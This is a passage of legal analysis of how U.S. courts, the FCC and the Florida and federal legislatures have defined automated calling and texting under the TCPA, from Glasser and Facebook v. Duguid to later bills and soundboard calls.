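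To answer the complaint about mindless work, Hilton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to imagine that Hilton had hired the singer Billy Joel to dial numbers by hand as quickly as possible while other people handled the conversations. Customers might still have faced awkward pauses and dropped calls, but a human would clearly have placed the calls. The same is true of an employee who dials from a printed list they didn't choose. The TCPA has never required the person dialing to exercise judgment, so a lack of discretion cannot by itself make a call automatic.

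The example is less helpful to Hilton on cost. Someone dialing by hand has to press ten keys for each call. A "Make Call" button reduces that to one, which removes much of the expense of human dialing.

### The FCC's answer on peer-to-peer texting

Texting platforms had adopted a similar design. On a "peer-to-peer" (P2P) platform, a person sends each message separately and can converse with anyone who replies. In 2018 the P2P Alliance, a coalition of companies that provide such platforms and organizations that use them, asked the FCC to confirm that the autodialer limits did not apply. Its supporters included Vote.org and the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The Alliance said senders could use a prepared script, edit it or write their own message, which would give them more freedom than Hilton's clickers had.

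In *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (June 2020), the FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau wrote that a platform is not an autodialer if it cannot send a text "without a person actively and affirmatively manually dialing each one".

The second part of the condition makes the ruling stricter, because a platform can fail over a feature that nobody uses. If the furniture chain's platform has a click-to-send screen and a separate "send all" button, it would fail the bureau's condition even if the chain never used that button and a person sent every text individually. The platform would still be able to send more than one message at a time.

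The bureau did not decide whether any real platform met the condition, saying that the record lacked the facts to confirm that any platform worked as the Alliance claimed. It also did not explain what "manually dialing" means on a screen that already displays the recipient's number. If a click on "send" counts, many P2P platforms probably qualify. If the sender has to enter or at least select the number, a platform that loads the next recipient automatically may not. The bureau adopted the wording, with little change, from the Alliance's description of its own product.

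The National Consumer Law Center and other groups had objected that these platforms send huge numbers of texts very quickly. They argued that each person's part was "so vanishingly small as to be meaningless", and that telemarketers would move to P2P systems to escape the law. The bureau replied that the number of messages does not determine whether equipment is an autodialer. It wrote that the TCPA was never meant to stop every type of call, and that callers whose equipment requires manual dialing are "by definition" not evading the Act.

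The bureau had the stronger argument about volume. The statutory definition sets no limit on the number of calls, and a large team of people dialing by hand can make a great many. But the groups had also argued that a tiny human contribution should not count as manual dialing. Saying that manual systems are outside the law does not answer that argument, because the groups disputed that these systems were manual.

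The bureau was also inconsistent about what volume can show. In its introduction, it says that high volume is "not probative" of whether equipment is an autodialer, which would mean that volume isn't evidence at all, but it later says only that volume is "not determinative". The second statement is easier to defend. If one employee's account sends 10,000 texts in a minute, nobody clicked to send each one. The total alone proves little, but the number of messages per person per minute can help show whether a platform works as its maker says.

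On July 24, 2020, six consumer and public interest groups asked the full FCC to review the ruling, according to Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2020). In the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Groups Application for Review*, they argued that companies had created the platforms just to evade the TCPA, and that the bureau had implicitly relied on unsupported claims about how automated the platforms were. The bureau could fairly answer that it had approved no platform, but its caution also lets a company describe its product in the bureau's words and start sending, and nobody has to check the description until a recipient sues.

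### Can *Duran* and *Glasser* both be right?

Glasser told the Supreme Court that the Second, Seventh and Ninth Circuits ignored anything a person did before the dialing, while the Eleventh Circuit counted it. Hilton's lawyers replied that the decisions were consistent, because the nightclub's employee clicked once to text a whole list, while Hilton's employees clicked once for each call. On this reading, a system is automatic if one human command can produce many calls, but not if each call needs its own command.

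That rule explains both results, and both courts could probably have accepted it. *Duran* excluded tapping a phone contact, which is one command for one call. *Glasser* accepted that switching on a machine is not enough. The two tests still depend on different human acts, as the two examples below show.

| Source of the test | Human act that makes a system manual | One click for a batch | One click per call |
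|---|---|---|---|
| Crunch's argument in *Marks* | Any act at all | Manual | Manual |
| Trial judge in *Duran* | Choosing the time | Manual | Probably manual |
| Second Circuit in *Duran* | Entering a number, or doing the equivalent, for an individual call | Automatic | Unclear |
| Eleventh Circuit in *Glasser* | Starting each call | Probably automatic | Manual |
| FCC bureau | Manually dialing each number | Automatic | Depends on whether a click is dialing |

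The Second Circuit's entry for one click per call is unclear because the opinion can be read in two ways. Hilton's lawyers argued that pressing "Make Call" is no different from tapping a contact, which is right if constructive dialing means giving a command that reaches one number. But Cabranes described constructive dialing as equivalent to inputting the number, and Hilton's clickers did not input or select anything. The software showed them a number, and they clicked to send it to the server. A court that took "one step removed" literally could have held that they were only instructing a machine to dial.

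The redial button is a useful test of that stricter reading. Someone who presses it does not enter a number or pick one from a list, because the phone remembers the last one, yet few people would call the call automatic. It may seem manual because the person usually knows whom they are calling and wants to reach them. A clicker who presses a similar button thousands of times a day to call strangers gives the same kind of command with much less thought.

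*Glasser* is also ambiguous about whether one command can start several calls and still count as manual dialing. In the smartphone comparison, Sutton wrote that nobody would call it automatic dialing to tell a phone to call a stored contact "(or several contacts)", which suggests that it can. *Duran* dealt with lists that often ran to hundreds or thousands of numbers. Neither court said how to classify a button that texts five people, although the bureau's condition would exclude any platform that has one.

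The outcomes in *Duran* and *Glasser* are compatible, but the courts' reasons are less so. Requiring one command per call has a practical advantage, because a court can use logs to check whether each message followed a separate click. It is much harder to prove how carefully somebody thought before clicking. The requirement also means that a company has to pay people to click, and a person who notices something wrong can at least stop.

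The disadvantage of this approach is that it counts human acts whether or not they affect anything, so companies can make each act smaller and still satisfy it. Suppose the furniture chain's employee holds down the Enter key, and the keyboard repeats the "send" command 30 times a second. All 10,000 texts would go out in under six minutes, each with its own command in the log. A judge might well say that the employee made one choice, not 10,000, but would then need to explain why 10,000 rapid clicks by someone who cannot skip a name are different.

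Requiring the person to have some influence over each call would avoid that problem, but the rule would be harder to apply. Courts would have to decide whether someone who clicks to place calls has enough influence if they could skip a number but never do, and whether an employee dialing by hand from a compulsory list has enough. In a footnote to *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court declined to decide how much automation is too much. The Court instead narrowed the definition of an autodialer by focusing on the number generator.

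## What did the Supreme Court decide, and what followed?

In 2014 Facebook sent Noah Duguid several texts warning that somebody had tried to log in to his account from an unknown browser, though he had never had a Facebook account. His mobile number may once have belonged to a user who had signed up for the warnings. He could not get the texts to stop, so he brought a class action under the TCPA.

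Facebook's software sent those texts without anyone at the company choosing to send them. When it detected a login attempt, it looked up the number stored with the account and sent a message. Facebook argued that its equipment did not use a random or sequential number generator. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived it because, under its earlier decision in *Marks*, automatically dialing stored numbers was enough to meet the definition. The Second and Sixth Circuits also read the definition to cover stored lists, while the Third, Seventh and Eleventh did not.

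In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), all nine Supreme Court justices sided with Facebook. Sotomayor wrote for eight of them, including Barrett, who had written the Seventh Circuit's decision before joining the Court. Alito agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning.

### One phrase and two verbs

The parties disagreed about the first part of the definition, which requires equipment to be able to "store or produce" telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". Duguid argued that the last phrase modifies only "produce", so a machine that stores numbers and dials them would qualify even without a generator. Facebook argued that it modifies both verbs, so a machine would have to use a generator either to store numbers or to produce them.

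Sotomayor adopted Facebook's reading, mainly on grammatical grounds. A phrase that follows a list of parallel verbs normally applies to all of them, and the comma before "using" supported this reading. She gave the example of a teacher telling students not to complete or check their homework, using homework-help websites. Students would understand that they could still complete their homework without those websites.

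Duguid replied that machines do not use a generator to store numbers. The Supreme Court conceded that this use of "store" sounds odd, but pointed to patents from as early as 1988 for devices that used a random number generator to store numbers for later calls. Duguid's reading would also have covered almost every modern mobile phone, since phones store numbers and dial them. Justice Sotomayor wrote that this was much broader than Congress had intended.

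Alito distrusted the grammatical rule. He offered the sentence "On Saturday, he relaxes and exercises vigorously", which nobody reads to mean that the man relaxes vigorously. He argued that the homework example works only because everyone knows that teachers want homework done. If "complete" becomes "destroy", the grammar stays the same, but applying the phrase to both verbs produces nonsense. The majority answered that Alito's sentences had a different structure from the statute, and agreed that such rules are only tools.

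If the sense of a sentence matters as much as Alito thought, the smartphone problem probably contributed more to Duguid's loss than the comma did, though Duguid had an answer to that problem.

### "How much automation is too much"

Duguid argued that an ordinary phone is not an autodialer because it relies on human intervention. If the justices had accepted this argument, the definition of an autodialer could have covered Facebook's login texts without covering one person's lunch invitation to another.

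In footnote 6 of its opinion, the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Sotomayor wrote that all devices need some human intervention, whether a person programs a phone to answer texts in "do not disturb" mode or commands a computer to produce and dial random numbers. The Court declined to read the TCPA as requiring "such a difficult line-drawing exercise" about how much automation is too much.

The justices said in this footnote that testing for human involvement would be difficult, but they did not say it would be impossible, as a company's lawyers could argue. They were also interpreting a definition that never mentions human involvement. If a legislature put such a test into a statute, judges would have to apply it.

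The footnote also rebuts only the weakest version of the test, under which any human act makes a system manual. The Ninth Circuit had already rejected that version in *Marks*. The footnote does not defeat a rule that requires a separate human command for each message. Under that rule, both of Sotomayor's examples are automatic, because a person acts once and the machine then works alone. Facebook's texts would also have been easy to classify.

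The "do not disturb" reply raises the same difficulty as the "I'm driving" text in *Glasser*. Judges can easily classify either message as automatic, but a law that imposes heavy damages for automation alone will punish some harmless automation, unless it also requires something else, such as a minimum number of messages.

### Generators that only put a list in order

After *Duguid*, plaintiffs had to find a number generator in systems that worked from lists. Many could find one that generated random numbers, but not telephone numbers. For example, if the furniture chain's software picks customers at random, it may generate the number 7,312 and text whoever is on that line of the list.

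Footnote 7 of *Duguid* seemed to help plaintiffs. Duguid had argued that a machine using a generator to store numbers must also produce them, which would make the word "store" redundant. The Supreme Court replied that an autodialer might use a random number generator to choose the order in which to pick phone numbers from "a preproduced list", and then store those numbers to dial later. If using a generator to order a list was enough, many ordinary texting platforms could count as autodialers.

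David Borden made this argument against the insurance seller eFinancial. Borden had asked for life insurance quotes on Progressive's website, where, under the small print, users agreed to receive eFinancial's texts. He alleged that eFinancial used a sequential number generator to decide when to text each person on its list, based on the days since that person had filled in the form. In the Ninth Circuit's *Borden v. eFinancial, LLC* (2022), Lee held that the generator must generate telephone numbers. The definition begins with "telephone numbers" and ends with dialing "such numbers", and a number that only sets someone's place in line isn't dialed. Lee presumed that Congress also meant telephone numbers in the phrase between them, "random or sequential number generator".

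Lee also checked the source cited in footnote 7, a brief by the trade group PACE. The "preproduced list" in that brief consisted of numbers that a machine had generated at random or in sequence, whereas eFinancial's numbers came from customers. This is a good answer because it explains why the justices chose the example. A machine that generates a block of numbers, shuffles them and dials them the next day can still reach a hospital ward, but numbers provided by people who asked for insurance quotes are unlikely to belong to one.

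Marina Soliman lost on the same point in the Second Circuit's *Soliman v. Subway Franchisee Advertising Fund Trust, Ltd* (2024). She had signed up for Subway's offers by text, and on December 1, 2016 she received one for free chips. She replied "STOP" and got a message confirming she was unsubscribed, but four days later Subway texted her another offer. She alleged that Subway's supplier used a number generator to select and order numbers from a stored list. Chin, writing for the majority, agreed with *Borden* and with similar rulings by the Third and Eighth Circuits. He added that even if footnote 7 supported Soliman, a "stray example in a footnote" had to yield to the main text.

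Some judges disagreed. Judge Nardacci dissented in *Soliman*, and Shipkevich PLLC's *2nd Circuit Narrowly Interprets TCPA* reports that the judge thought the majority had misread the statute. Another plaintiff tried the ordering argument in the Ninth Circuit's *Brickman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2022). Judge VanDyke followed *Borden* because it was binding but wrote separately to question it. Federal trial judges in Colorado and Texas had accepted the ordering argument.

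Soliman's lawyers asked the full Second Circuit to reconsider. "[T]here is no such thing as a random or sequential telephone number generator," they wrote in *Soliman v Subway Petition Rehearing En Banc* (2024), arguing that programmers use general number-generating tools that are older than the TCPA. This fairly describes software, since a program can make up phone numbers by running an ordinary generator and treating the result as ten digits to dial. But a law can define a machine by what it uses the generator for. If any generator were enough, a program that counted 1, 2, 3 down a contact list might qualify, and the smartphone problem would return.

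### A simple test that few dialers meet

As most appeals courts now read *Duguid*, most cases depend on whether the equipment can generate telephone numbers. Judges can often answer that question quickly. *Borden* and *Soliman* ended on the complaints alone because the plaintiffs described systems that worked from lists, while *Satterfield* and *King* went back for more evidence.

The definition still includes the word "capacity", so a company whose software could generate numbers but never did might seem at risk. The Third Circuit reduced that risk in *Panzarella v. Navient*, a 2022 case about calls to people on borrower lists. According to the Second Circuit's summary, the ruling depended on how the company had obtained the numbers it called. That resembles the actual-use test O'Rielly had wanted from the FCC.

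The test is simple partly because it leaves out most of what people dislike about automated messages. Facebook's system texted a stranger and gave him no working way to stop it, and Subway's texted a customer who had just opted out, but neither system counted as an autodialer. Duguid had called number generation a "senescent technology". The Supreme Court answered that this might or might not be true, but judges could not update the law. Shanor also describes the technology as obsolescent in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*.

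The furniture chain can therefore text its 10,000 customers with one command, without paying someone to click 10,000 times, and owe nothing under the autodialer provision. Under federal law, *Duguid* largely removed Hilton's reason for using clicker agents, because the company was calling people from its own records.

### Calls and lawsuits after 2021

Duguid had warned of a "torrent of robocalls" if he lost. Sotomayor thought this greatly overstated, because the TCPA's separate ban on artificial and prerecorded voices still applied. Her answer works for recorded calls but not for texts. Soliman had also argued that Subway's texts used an "artificial voice", but the Second Circuit held that a voice has to be audible.

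A count of all robocalls would be a poor test of Duguid's prediction because it would include recorded calls that were illegal both before and after the ruling, calls from scammers who ignore the law, and pharmacy reminders that people agreed to. The ruling should mainly affect marketing texts and live sales calls that software dials from a list, when the recipients haven't consented. Even a clear rise in those after April 2021 could have other causes, such as cheaper texting or callers switching to texts as phone companies blocked more calls.

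Lawsuits continued after *Duguid*, but the mix of claims seems to have changed. TCPAWorld counted more than 1,000 class actions in the first seven months of 2025, and again in the same months of 2026. Skadden's *7th Circuit Finds That the Private Right of Action* (2026) refers to a recent wave of do-not-call cases over texts that have "flooded federal court dockets". Lawyers who could no longer win autodialer cases had a reason to bring claims that don't depend on what equipment was used, so *Duguid* probably contributed to the shift. Its effect on the total number of lawsuits is much harder to judge, because that also depends on how many texts companies send and how many law firms look for such cases.

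### Judges no longer have to follow the FCC

As plaintiffs turned to other parts of the TCPA, judges gained more freedom to reinterpret them. *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* concerned unsolicited fax advertisements, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v McKesson Corp* (2025) explains. The Hobbs Act sends direct challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts. The Supreme Court had to decide whether a trial judge in a private lawsuit therefore had to accept the FCC's reading of the TCPA.

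The Supreme Court ruled 6-3 on June 20, 2025 that the judge did not have to follow the agency's interpretation of the law. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, trial judges must work out the law's meaning themselves but give the agency's view "appropriate respect".

This changed little for autodialers, because *Duguid* had already settled most of the definition and the Second Circuit had given the FCC's orders little weight in *Soliman*. But it means the FCC cannot restore a broader definition just by announcing one. It also weakens rulings that favor companies. For example, a texting platform that relied on the FCC bureau's 2020 statement about peer-to-peer texting now has to persuade a judge that the bureau was right.

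The larger effects have been on the FCC's rules implementing the statute. One such rule requires written consent for telemarketing, although the Act itself does not say that consent must be in writing. The Fifth Circuit has since held that oral consent can be enough.

### Is a text a "call"?

Congress wrote the TCPA before people sent texts, and the FCC later decided that a text counts as a call. In *Duguid*, the justices assumed that the autodialer limits cover texts because neither party disputed that. After *McLaughlin*, defendants began to dispute that a text is a call, especially under § 227(c)(5), which lets a person sue after receiving "more than one telephone call" in a year in violation of the do-not-call rules.

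Trial judges split almost at once over whether texts count as calls under the TCPA. Two federal courts reached opposite results on the same day, July 21, 2025 (Financial Services Perspectives, 2025). By November, three courts had excluded texts, while others still included them (Kilpatrick, *TCPA*, 2025). In early 2026, a Louisiana court allowed a claim over texts to proceed (Backman and Taub, *When Is a Text a Call?*, 2026), but an Ohio judge ruled against such a claim in March (TCPAWorld, *THE TCPA TEXTS SPLIT GROWS!*, 2026). Several judges in the Eleventh Circuit have also ruled against these claims, and one of those cases is on appeal (Faegre Drinker, *Courts in Eleventh Circuit Find No Private Right of Action Under 227(c)*, 2026).

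The appeals courts' two main decisions rely on different definitions of a call. In *Howard*, the Ninth Circuit defined a call as an attempt to communicate by telephone, which includes a text. The judges added that a text usually makes the phone light up, sound or vibrate, so it interrupts people much as a ringing phone does. They said they would have reached this conclusion without deferring to the FCC.

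The Seventh Circuit looked instead at what "telephone" meant in 1991. In *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, people had received texts advertising home sleep tests, some after replying "STOP" or joining the do-not-call registry. According to Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not ‘Telephone Calls’ Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026), the court reasoned that dictionaries then defined a telephone as an instrument for reproducing sounds at a distance, and a text reproduces no sound. Congress had also used a broader term, "telephone solicitation", elsewhere in the same subsection, and the judges presumed it chose the narrower one deliberately.

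The argument about "solicitation" is the better of the two because it depends on a choice Congress made in the statute. But it awkwardly allows the do-not-call rules to forbid a text message while giving its recipient no right to sue over it under that subsection. The National Law Review commentary questions whether the two appeals courts truly disagree, because *Howard* concerned § 227(b), which refers to "any call". A judge could accept both decisions, though the Seventh Circuit's definition of a telephone would be hard to confine to one subsection.

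Suppose a company keeps sending sales messages to a mobile phone after the owner has told it to stop. The owner's possible claims under the TCPA now look roughly like this:

| Message | Autodialer claim | Recorded-voice claim | Do-not-call claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to a number on a list | No | No | Depends on the court |
| Live call to a number on a list | No | No | Yes |
| Recorded call to a number on a list | No | Yes | Yes |
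| Text to a generated number | Yes, if a text is a call | No | Depends on the court |

Recipients have the least federal protection against batch texts sent from a list, which are the cheapest way for most companies to reach many customers. If Soliman lived in Illinois and received the same texts today, she would probably have none of these federal claims. Companies elsewhere are trying to get the same result. Law360's *Zillow Seeks Dismissal Of Fresh TCPA Class Action Over Texts* reports that the property website Zillow asked a court in October 2026 to dismiss a new class action, arguing that its texts were not "phone calls".

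State law fills part of the gap. *Steidinger* applies in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and Cooley points out that Indiana's and Wisconsin's telemarketing laws expressly include texts. Both states prohibit sales texts to numbers on their do-not-call lists, whatever equipment sends them.

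## How have legislatures tried to write a better definition?

Florida enacted a law in 2021 that restricts automated sales calls and texts without mentioning number generators. A seller needs the recipient's written consent if the call "involves an automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers". Recipients can sue for $500 per violation, according to the law firm Goodwin's *The Florida Do Not Call Act* (2021). The Florida House of Representatives passed the bill 115 to 0, according to its *Telephone Solicitation* (2021). The law restored much of the protection that *Duguid* had taken away, although the law firm Benesch (2021) notes that legislators introduced it before the Supreme Court ruled.

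Besides leaving out the generator, Florida's law requires that a call "involve" the automated system, so a feature that nobody used should not count. The TCPA's definition instead depends on what the equipment has the "capacity" to do. The Florida law also applies only to sales calls, so it doesn't cover Jim's lunch invitation to Jane, however broadly a judge reads "automated system". This limit let Florida's legislators describe the equipment broadly without outlawing ordinary smartphone use.

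### What changed when "or" became "and"

Under the 2021 wording, as Goodwin reads it, a system is automated if it either selects a number or dials it. A predictive dialer is covered because it dials. On a click-to-send platform, a person clicks, but software usually determines whose number appears next. If that counts as "selection", the platform is covered despite the click. Hilton's system would be covered even more clearly, since its software picked out the customers who met the marketing team's criteria.

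This wording may reach further than legislators intended. It could cover a call that an employee dials by hand if a sales database chose the customer, because software still did the selecting.

In 2023 Florida changed one word. Under the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 761* (2023), the phrase became "selection and dialing", so a system now has to do both. The law defines neither term, and judges could read them in more than one way, but the wording suggests these results:

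| System | "Selection or dialing" (2021) | "Selection and dialing" (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive dialer or batch sending | Covered | Covered if taking the next number from a list is selection |
| Click-to-send, with software loading each number | Covered if loading the number is selection, or if a click is not dialing | Covered only if loading the number is selection and a click is not dialing |
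| Person dials a number that software chose | Covered | Not covered |
| Person chooses a number and dials it | Not covered | Not covered |

"Selection" could mean taking the next number from a list or deciding who goes on the list. Under the second meaning, a company could keep its predictive dialer from being covered by the 2023 law by having an employee compile the list, which is a good reason for a judge to prefer the first meaning. For click-to-send platforms, the result under the amendment can again depend on whether a click counts as dialing, the question on which the reasoning in *Duran* and *Glasser* differed.

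The choice between "or" and "and" also affects how companies can redesign their systems to fall outside the definition. Under "or", people have to take over both selecting and dialing, while under "and" they need to take over only one. A company will choose whichever is cheaper, which is probably having a person click to dial.

Oklahoma's Telephone Solicitation Act of 2022 and Maryland's Stop the Spam Calls Act of 2023 used Florida's original phrase, "selection or dialing". Florida's amendment did not change either law, so a company using one platform nationwide could need consent for a call to Tulsa but not for the same call to Tampa.

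### The lawsuits behind Florida's amendment

Florida's legislators amended the state's telemarketing law in response to an increase in litigation after the state gave recipients the right to sue, according to ALFA International's *Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA)*, a guide from a network of law firms. The law firm Klein Moynihan Turco's *Florida Senate Approves Florida Telemarketing Law Amendment* (2023) describes a "proliferation of claims". The National Law Review's *Florida Dials Back State's Mini-TCPA* calls many of the class actions abusive and says they concerned technical violations that harmed nobody. These accounts side with the businesses that were sued, and a recipient might not agree that an unwanted sales text is harmless.

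A 2022 bill had already proposed "selection and dialing", according to a Florida Legislature analysis. The 2023 bill at first defined "automatic telephone dialing system", the TCPA's term, but a subcommittee removed the definition in March (Florida House of Representatives, *Telephone Solicitation*, 2023). Florida therefore kept its own test, which does not require a number generator. Goodwin (2023) warned businesses that they still had to take extra steps when calling Florida.

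Other parts of the amendment may have protected businesses more than the word "and" did. The consent rule now covers only "unsolicited" sales calls, a term that excludes calls to anyone who has had a business relationship with the seller. The furniture chain could therefore text its past customers in Florida using any equipment.

People who receive sales texts must also reply "STOP" before they can sue, and they can sue only if the texts continue 15 days later. Subway's second offer reached Marina Soliman four days after she opted out, which would be too soon to support a claim under this rule. The amendment also applied to class actions already under way if a judge had not yet certified them. These provisions would make it hard to tell how much the change from "or" to "and" contributed to any drop in Florida lawsuits after 2023.

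### Human intervention in the federal bills

In Congress, Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, tried to write the human intervention test into the TCPA itself. According to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone & Markey Introduce Bills to Stop Robocalls* (2018), he introduced the first Stopping Bad Robocalls Act in June 2018. This was less than three months after the D.C. Circuit set aside the FCC's explanation of what counts as an autodialer. The 2019 version, H.R. 946, would have replaced the law's term for autodialers with "robocall".

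The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stopping Bad Robocalls Act* (2019) defines a robocall as one made with equipment that makes "a series of calls" to stored or generated numbers. It exempts a call if the caller demonstrates that the equipment "requires substantial additional human intervention to dial or place a call" "after a human initiates the series of calls". Calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice are robocalls regardless of human intervention.

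Much of this wording addresses arguments that companies had made in court. The nightclub in *Duran* could not have relied on the fact that an employee uploaded a list and started the sending, because the act that starts a series does not count under the bill. The exemption seems to require a human act for each call, since it refers to what the equipment needs to place "a call", though "each call" would have been clearer.

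The word "requires" also matters because, as under the FCC bureau's 2020 ruling, an unused "send all" button could disqualify a platform. An employee who read and edited every text on that platform might therefore still be sending robocalls.

The word "demonstrates" puts the burden of proof on the caller, who usually has the records. A recipient would have to show that the equipment made a series of calls to stored numbers, and the caller would then have to prove what its employees did. Hilton won *Glasser* because nobody disputed that its employees clicked. Under this wording, it might have had to prove how much those employees could decide.

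H.R. 946 had 58 Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and it died after a subcommittee hearing in April 2019, according to LegiScan's *Stopping Bad Robocalls Act* (2019). Its successor, H.R. 3375, passed the House by 429 votes to 3 that July. *House passes Stopping Bad Robocalls Act*, from the telecoms software company TransNexus, reports that sponsors secured passage by removing the new definition and leaving the matter to the FCC. The House-passed text kept the term "automatic telephone dialing systems" and required the FCC to write rules about calls made with them. The bill died in the Senate. That December, Congress passed a different robocall law, the TRACED Act, which left the 1991 definition unchanged.

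After *Duguid*, Pallone tried again in January 2024 with the Do Not Disturb Act (H.R. 7116). AGORA's *Do Not Disturb Act* (2024), a copy of the bill in a database of AI legislation, has a simpler exemption, for equipment that "requires substantial human intervention" before a call or text goes out. The new text did not assign the burden of proving that intervention. Courts often put it on whoever claims an exemption, but a company could argue that this exemption was part of the definition, which the person suing has to prove the equipment meets.

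The 2024 bill also dropped the reference to "a series of calls", so equipment could qualify by sending one text to one stored number, as Jim's phone does. Whether Jim needed Jane's consent would depend on whether the phone "requires" substantial human intervention, and many phones can send an automatic reply without any. The 2019 bill gave Jim a better defense, because one lunch invitation is not a series of calls.

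The QUIET Act, which two other House members introduced on the same day in 2024, used the same definition for a narrower purpose. It would have left the autodialer rules in place and required anyone making a robocall to disclose at the start if AI is emulating a human being, according to AGORA's *QUIET Act* (2024). A House member reintroduced it as H.R. 1027 in February 2025, and The Lobby News' *QUIET Act* (2025) describes a similar exclusion for equipment that requires substantial human intervention. Congress Docket, an unofficial bill tracker, also lists a Senate version, S. 3354.

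| Bill | Who must prove the intervention? | Needed for each call? | Does it define "substantial"? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping Bad Robocalls Act, H.R. 946 (2019) | The caller | Probably; starting the series does not count | No | Died after a hearing |
| Do Not Disturb Act, H.R. 7116 (2024) | Not stated | Probably | No | Died in subcommittee |
| QUIET Act, H.R. 7123 (2024) | Not stated | Probably | No | Died; House successor pending in May 2026 |

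LegiScan's *Do Not Disturb Act* (2024) lists ten sponsors, all Democrats, and no action after the bill was referred to a subcommittee. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reported that H.R. 1027 was pending and that the current Congress had held no hearings specific to robocalls. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire.

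### Is "substantial" too vague?

Lawyers for businesses quickly noticed that the Do Not Disturb Act did not explain its main exemption. JD Supra's *New Bill to Modernize the TCPA Would Significantly Expand Potential Liability* notes that the bill does not specify how much intervention is "substantial". A law firm's post, the National Law Review's *Massive Proposed TCPA Changes Hit Congress*, makes the same point and raises the question of whether the bill would cover every smartphone. The Ecommerce Innovation Alliance, a trade group, argues in *Pallone Proposes TCPA Amendments to Overrule Supreme Court* that the bill would create uncertainty even for businesses that follow the law.

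This is a serious objection because a company that misjudges the word "substantial" could owe millions of dollars in damages, and it may not learn of its mistake until it has sent every text. But technical wording has not given companies much certainty either. Before *Duguid*, they spent years in court over the meaning of "capacity" and "store", and over whether a phrase applied to one verb or two.

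Consumer groups had argued in 2019 that companies were exploiting the technical definition. The National Consumer Law Center's *The "Stopping Bad Robocalls Act" would reinforce decades-old consumer protections from robocalls* (2019) accused callers of evading the law by having a person start hundreds of calls with one keystroke and then claiming to have dialed manually. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing transcript, *Legislating to Stop the Onslaught of Annoying Robocalls* (2020), records Margot Saunders, a lawyer at the center, telling a subcommittee that businesses wanted a definition that would "not cover any systems currently in use". She predicted that if they got it, consumers would have no protection against automated texts. The do-not-call rules remained, so her prediction was too strong, but after *Duguid* it was close to right about the autodialer limits.

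A better definition could change how a retailer or a debt collector designs its calling system, but it will not stop people who are already committing fraud. Robert Latta, the subcommittee's senior Republican, wanted Congress to concentrate on scammers and protect useful messages from schools, banks and doctors. Saunders (2019), in *Legislating to Stop the Onslaught of Annoying Robocalls*, replied in effect that big companies made most of the unwanted calls. She cited estimates from YouMail, a call-blocking company, that 47 percent of robocalls in March 2019 were scams and 33 percent were telemarketing or debt collection. The scam figure included some real businesses that had disguised their numbers.

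For those companies, a word like "substantial" has the advantage of letting a judge reject a trick that the legislature did not foresee. Few judges would accept holding down the Enter key as substantial intervention, for example. The word is less helpful when an employee could skip a name but never does. Two judges could easily disagree about that, and the furniture chain could not know in advance which one it would get.

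A legislature could instead list what a person has to do. It might exempt a text only if someone chose the recipient, could change the message and gave a separate command to send it. The furniture chain could then build a system to meet the list, and a court could check the system's logs. But the chain's software maker would soon test the limits of each item, for example by adding a "select all" box, since an employee who ticks it has arguably chosen 10,000 recipients.

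None of the three bills contains such a list, but H.R. 946 would have required the FCC to clarify which equipment was covered and to write rules that "prevent circumvention or evasion". The agency could then have responded to new designs without waiting for Congress. Courts might also have given those rules more weight than they have given the FCC's earlier interpretations since *McLaughlin*, because Congress would have expressly told the agency to fill in the details.

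The QUIET Act reduces the harm from vagueness in another way, by making less depend on the definition. A company unsure whether its system is exempt could add a sentence saying that it uses AI, which is much easier than getting written consent from everyone on its list. The 2024 text also gave recipients no new right to sue over a missing disclosure.

In both 2024 bills, the exemption for human intervention applies only to the part of the definition about equipment. A call that uses an artificial voice, or a text that contains "an artificially generated message", is still a robocall even if a person deliberately makes each call or sends each text.

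## Does a recorded or AI voice count as automated when a person steers it?

The TCPA's ban on calls with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" depends on what the recipient hears. The ban is easy to apply to a recording that plays from start to finish. It is harder to apply to soundboard software, because a call-center worker listens to the customer, answers by playing recorded clips, and can also break in and speak.

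The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes "response keys" that play phrases such as "I understand", "exactly" or "yeah". A key may also play a recorded statement that the agent is a real person who is using audio clips. That statement is true, but the customer can't easily check it.

According to the D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the industry said that recorded clips deliver information and disclaimers accurately and make call centers more cost-effective. It also said that soundboard software creates jobs for people whose accent or disability would otherwise make them hard for customers to understand. Employers also benefit because one worker can run several calls at once.

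### Two letters from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has telemarketing rules separate from the TCPA. Since 2003 they have required telemarketers to connect a customer to a sales agent within two seconds of the customer's greeting, which effectively banned sales calls that consisted only of a recording. In 2008 the FTC went further and required written consent for any sales call that "delivers a prerecorded message". It explained that such calls can be far more intrusive "when there is no human being on the other end of the line".

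A soundboard call has a person on the line, so the telemarketer Call Assistant asked the FTC's staff whether the new rule applied. The company said its agents heard every word the customer spoke, decided what to play in response and could interrupt any recording. In September 2009 Lois Greisman, an FTC official, replied that the rule did not prohibit such calls. Greisman reasoned that the FTC had been worried about recordings that turn the telephone into a one-way advertising device, whereas Call Assistant had described a two-way conversation controlled by a live person. The reply was only a staff opinion, and it applied only if companies worked as Call Assistant had described.

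Many apparently did not, since customers complained that they got irrelevant answers, that nobody came on the line when they asked for a person, and that calls ended when they asked questions. The FTC also learned that operators "were often juggling multiple calls at once". Companies that did this cited the 2009 letter as a defense when consumers sued them.

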